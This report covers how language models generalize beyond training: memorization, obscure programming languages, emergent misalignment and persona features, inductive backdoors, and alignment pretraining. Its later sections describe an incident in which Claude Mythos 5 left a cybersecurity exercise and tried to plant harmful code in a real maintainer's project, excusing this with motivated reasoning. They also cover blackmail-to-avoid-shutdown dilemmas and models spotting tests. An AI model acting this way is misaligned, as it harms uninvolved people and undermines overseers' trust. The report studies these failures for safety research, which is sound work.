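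Most code models have no public training data to search, so Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight of them indirectly. They changed prompts in small ways that a person would ignore, increased the changes step by step, and measured sensitivity as the largest fall in performance from one step to the next. Performance should fall abruptly if a model memorized the answer and gradually if it is using a general ability. Sensitivity was below 0.3 for summarizing code and between 0.4 and 0.7 for writing tests. It was also unexpectedly low on two collections of real software faults that researchers had suspected of leaking into training data.

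These scores are hard to use for forecasting. As Djiré and colleagues acknowledge, a model may be sensitive because it memorized the original or because it knows too little to handle the changed version. A low score is also ambiguous, because if a model does badly on the original prompt, its performance can't drop much further.

### Obscure programming languages

The same programming problem can be set in a familiar language or a very unfamiliar one. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems and asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve them in Python and JavaScript and in five languages that programmers invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, programs in Whitespace consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a program in Shakespeare reads like a play. The models received full documentation for each language. A problem counted as solved if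 the program passed all six tests.

| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

One of the medium problems is to program a shift cipher. The best models solved it in Python, so they could write a procedure that works for every shift, including those GPT-4 could not decode in 2023. No model solved any problem above the easiest level in the five obscure languages, with the documentation alone or with three example programs. The models had a general procedure for the cipher but could express it only in familiar languages.

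Familiarity predicts the drop from Python, but not the order of the other five languages. Befunge-98 has far fewer projects than Brainfuck but scored higher, and Shakespeare, the rarest, scored higher than Whitespace. Difficulty is the obvious reason, since the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose. Sharma and Chopra consider this more important than the lack of training data. A skilled programmer with the same documentation would also be much slower in Brainfuck than in Python. Wu and colleagues' version of Python, in which lists start at 1, is a cleaner test of familiarity because it changes little else, but their results are for models from 2023.

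The three example programs raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with an earlier study of Pyth, a terse language derived from Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples seem to help most when they connect a new notation to something the model can already do, as they did with addition in base 9.

The best score, 11.2%, came from GPT-5.4 when it could run its program, read the error messages and try again, up to five times. The limit of 32,000 tokens per response may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study, so its scores show how models performed in the first half of 2026, not the limit of what they can do.

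### Choosing a predictor

How often a fact appears in the training data is the better guide to whether a model will recall it correctly. Users usually can't count the documents that mention a fact, but they can judge whether many people write about it.

The best way to predict accuracy on a procedure depends on whether the model writes out its steps. When it doesn't, the GPT-4 results suggest that familiarity matters so much that the number of steps hardly matters. When the model does write out its steps, it makes sense to start from the number of steps and the size of the numbers, then lower the estimate if the rule is rare, the notation is unusual or the answer is improbable. A school problem with new names and numbers needs little adjustment, so difficulty alone should predict accuracy fairly well. For a language like Brainfuck, the adjustment is so large that it outweighs everything else.

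A model's lower accuracy on an unusual version of a task may also not show up on easy examples. On simple lists, o1-preview sorted equally well in alphabetical and reverse order, but it did worse in reverse order when every word began with "i". Someone who plans to rely on a model for an unusual version of a task should therefore test it on the hardest cases they expect, and compare the results with equally hard cases of the usual version.

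## Predicting how a model will act in situations absent from training

Knowing what a model can do is not enough to predict what it will do. A model that can write secure software can also write software with hidden flaws, and a model working unattended may face a choice that nobody foresaw. If it imitates the training examples closest to the new situation, people can predict its behavior by reading those examples. If it has learned a general trait or goal, such as honesty or a willingness to cheat, it may act on that in situations that look nothing like its training data.

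### Several rules that fit the same data

Suppose a shop trains a model on 1,000 refund requests. Every customer asked within the 30 days that the shop's policy allows, so the right reply was always to approve. At least three rules fit this data perfectly:

| Rule the model might learn | Refund request after 60 days | Request for another customer's address |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the shop's policy | Refuse | Refuse |
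| Give customers what they ask for | Approve | Hand it over |
| Approve refund requests | Approve | The rule gives no answer |

The shop can find out which rule the model learned only from a case where the rules lead to different responses, and the first such case may come from a real customer. Another million requests of the same kind would not help. The carrying shortcut in addition poses the same problem, since it matches real column addition until a column totals 9. Candidate rules for conduct, though, can be as broad as a whole character.

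### Bad code and bad character

Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) how broad the learned rule can be. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they went against its developers' intentions. The original model gave no such answers.

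*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two control experiments that help explain this. The effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code in an educational setting, so the flaws alone can't be the cause. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program has a different character from a teacher who shows students what a flaw looks like, and the model seems to have learned the character as well as the code.

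OpenAI researchers repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. They then asked it 44 unrelated questions and counted only answers that showed an intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Fine-tuning on wrong advice in any of the eight areas produced such answers, while fine-tuning on correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

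The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so they think the model already had a representation of a malicious character and training only had to strengthen it.

To look for this representation, they split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and checked which ones became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. Adding the most important one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They had found the features using text from pretraining, so the model could probably already represent this character before fine-tuning. This is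 abstraction in the sense used here, because the model went from faulty car advice to a general character and applied it to questions about money.

Several results limit how far the finding extends. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports six fine-tuning runs on risky financial advice, reckless sports advice or bad medical advice, with ordinary conversations making up half the data. Only one of the six models became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers to 18% of questions. Wang and colleagues found that the effect depended on the share of wrong answers in the data, and they could reverse the effect of the insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. Training that led a model to cheat on real programming tasks made it more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but not broadly malicious. Developers normally mix many kinds of data, so a small batch of bad examples is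 much less likely to change a commercial model's character than these experiments might suggest.

A model can learn too broad a rule even from harmless data. For *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then sometimes answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. "Use old names for birds" and "it is the nineteenth century" both fit the training data, and a person would probably have chosen the first. In another experiment, a model fine-tuned on 90 harmless personal details that together matched Adolf Hitler's life adopted his persona. A reviewer checking the examples one at a time would have found nothing wrong. But these were also narrow fine-tuning runs, so mixing in ordinary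 data might weaken the effect here too.

### Facts that no document states

A model can combine scattered evidence about facts as well as about character. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". One example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. That distance alone places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney, but circles around several known cities cross at one point, in this case Paris.

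Models were trained on the distances between known cities and five hidden cities, with about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. No training document said that City 50337 was Paris, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km away from it. The researchers added noise to the distances so that the models could not match them with memorized figures. After training, the models could often say which country City 50337 was in or what people eat there, without seeing any of the distances in the prompt or writing out any reasoning. In other tasks, models trained only on individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition.

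Treutlein and colleagues call this ability to infer unstated facts unreliable. The models failed to learn some of the functions, although GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both. Thousands of examples about one city are also much easier to combine than a few hints spread across trillions of tokens. Even so, removing every document that states a dangerous fact doesn't guarantee that the model won't know it, and reading the training data won't reveal every belief the model might act on.

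### What the corpus says about AI

Pretraining text contains many descriptions of AI systems, from research papers to science fiction, and an AI assistant could model its own behavior on them. An early hint of this was that a novel about a lonely computer had the highest influence score for an assistant's refusal to be shut down. Retraining gives more direct evidence. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about aligned AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

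This was the first controlled study of the question, and it covered one model size. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) nearly replicates it with a larger commercial model. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers suggest that the prompt reads like the opening of a dramatic story, and that where safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model behaves like the AI characters in its pretraining text.

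Kutasov and colleagues then trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of new stories about AI characters who act well. Misconduct in the dilemmas fell significantly, although the stories weren't written about blackmail or similar temptations. The model therefore can't have copied the right action from them. Something more general carried over, such as an expectation that AI characters behave decently. They don't know which features of the stories matter.

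### Stating a principle and acting on it

Asking a model about a principle it has learned can fail to predict how it will act, as an incident in July 2026 shows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026)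 reports that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI then replayed the incident without internet access. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in long tasks a summary periodically replaces the record of its earlier work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack and removed wording that implied the maintainer was simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. From the same starting point, they either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the situation.

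With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not described an attack as harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16, which included information about who would be harmed, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit prohibition headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in the main comparison often attacked even when they said that doing so would harm a real person. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The gap between what the models said and what they did varied with the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but small or absent for the others.

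Between 11% and 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model, contained written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for the answer that would let it continue. In 90% of its answers, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. Anthropic found a similar bias when it investigated separate incidents.

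One objection is that the replays were simulated, so a model that noticed this had no real person to harm. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison for this reason. The objection is weaker for Mythos 5, which had attacked a real person in the original incident while calling that person simulated. The training explanation is less certain, because AISI had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

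Answering a question about harm and working through a long, difficult task may draw on different parts of a model's training. Similarly, GPT-4 could usually name the next number in base 9 but did badly at adding in that base. A correct answer to an ethical question is therefore good evidence that the model can state the principle, but weak evidence that it will apply it when doing so means failing a task.

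### Teaching reasons

Developers have to decide what to teach a model so that it acts well in cases they did not foresee. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, compares clear rules with good judgment. Rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they can't cover every situation. Anthropic mostly favours judgment and explains its reasons, but keeps a few firm rules for cases where a mistake would be especially serious.

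The constitution also argues that a narrow rule can teach an unwanted trait. A model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the user, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. This is the mechanism of emergent misalignment applied to a well-meant rule. OpenAI made a similar shift in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to rely more on judgment where instructions run out. OpenAI is also exploring ways to train models on the reasons behind its principles.

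Kutasov and colleagues tested part of this idea by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measuring how often it acted unethically in dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Unethical actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well and reasons about its values | About 3% |
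| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right action in almost the same situation made little difference, although a model that imitates its nearest examples would be expected to improve. Adding reasons to the examples had a large effect. The advice data is even more informative because it contained no dilemma in which the AI itself had to act. Training on it worked as well as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

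The comparison does not quite test reasons against rules, because both sets of dilemmas showed the AI acting well and neither taught a list of rules. The instructions that produced the best reasoning also told the model to respect established rules and leave final decisions to people, so some of the reasons were reasons to follow rules. The last row of the table shows how much the results depended on the quality of the answers, which is hard to separate from whether they gave reasons. Anthropic also tested its own method on its own models, mostly with its own tests.

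Mythos 5 is a harder case for the method. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic had applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the dilemmas. Mythos 5 followed in June, so its training presumably included them too, yet it attacked in the replays even though it could explain why it should not. Reasons carried over from advice to blackmail scenarios, but apparently not reliably to long cybersecurity tasks. The explicit prohibition worked much better in the replays than giving the model facts that should have led it to the same conclusion. The prohibition was an instruction during a task rather than a rule taught in training, but its effect supports keeping some firm rules alongside the reasons.

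### Methods of forecasting

Reading the training data is the easiest way to predict how a model will act, and it works best for situations close to the examples. In other situations, it can suggest possibilities, such as a malicious persona after malicious examples, but not how likely they are. Before the experiments, few people reading a list of old bird names would have predicted that a model trained on it would talk about the telegraph.

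Checking a model's internal features can give an earlier warning than checking its answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature separated misaligned models from aligned ones, and it sometimes became more active before the models' answers showed any misalignment. But the researchers discovered the feature by studying models that were already misaligned, so a search for known features may miss a trait that nobody has seen before.

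The most direct method is to put a model in many simulated situations and count what it does. AISI built 100 scenarios similar to the July incident and ran each at least twice per model, recording how often the model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise. It also looked at the reasons models gave when they stopped short of this:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
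|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

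A model's reasons for stopping matter for forecasting. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no way to succeed, so its rate could rise if the attack became easier. This forecast relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined their actions.

A score of zero also does not rule out rare failures. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, a model with a true rate of 1% would make no attempt in 300 runs about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A 1% rate would produce about 100 attempts in 10,000 similar tasks. The actual uncertainty is larger because the runs covered only 100 scenarios, repeated three times each, and all of them were cybersecurity exercises.

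Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be testing its alignment. The later Anthropic models did this much more often, so AISI can't tell whether they have better values or are better at spotting such tests. GPT-6 Astra, on the other hand, might attack less often if it believed the results of its actions were real, since it stated in 89% of runs that they were fabricated.

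Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to take bad conduct seriously even when a model says that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said this in the original incident and was wrong. In 0.76% of its internal traffic, OpenAI has also found signs that its models believed they were in a simulation while they were doing real work.
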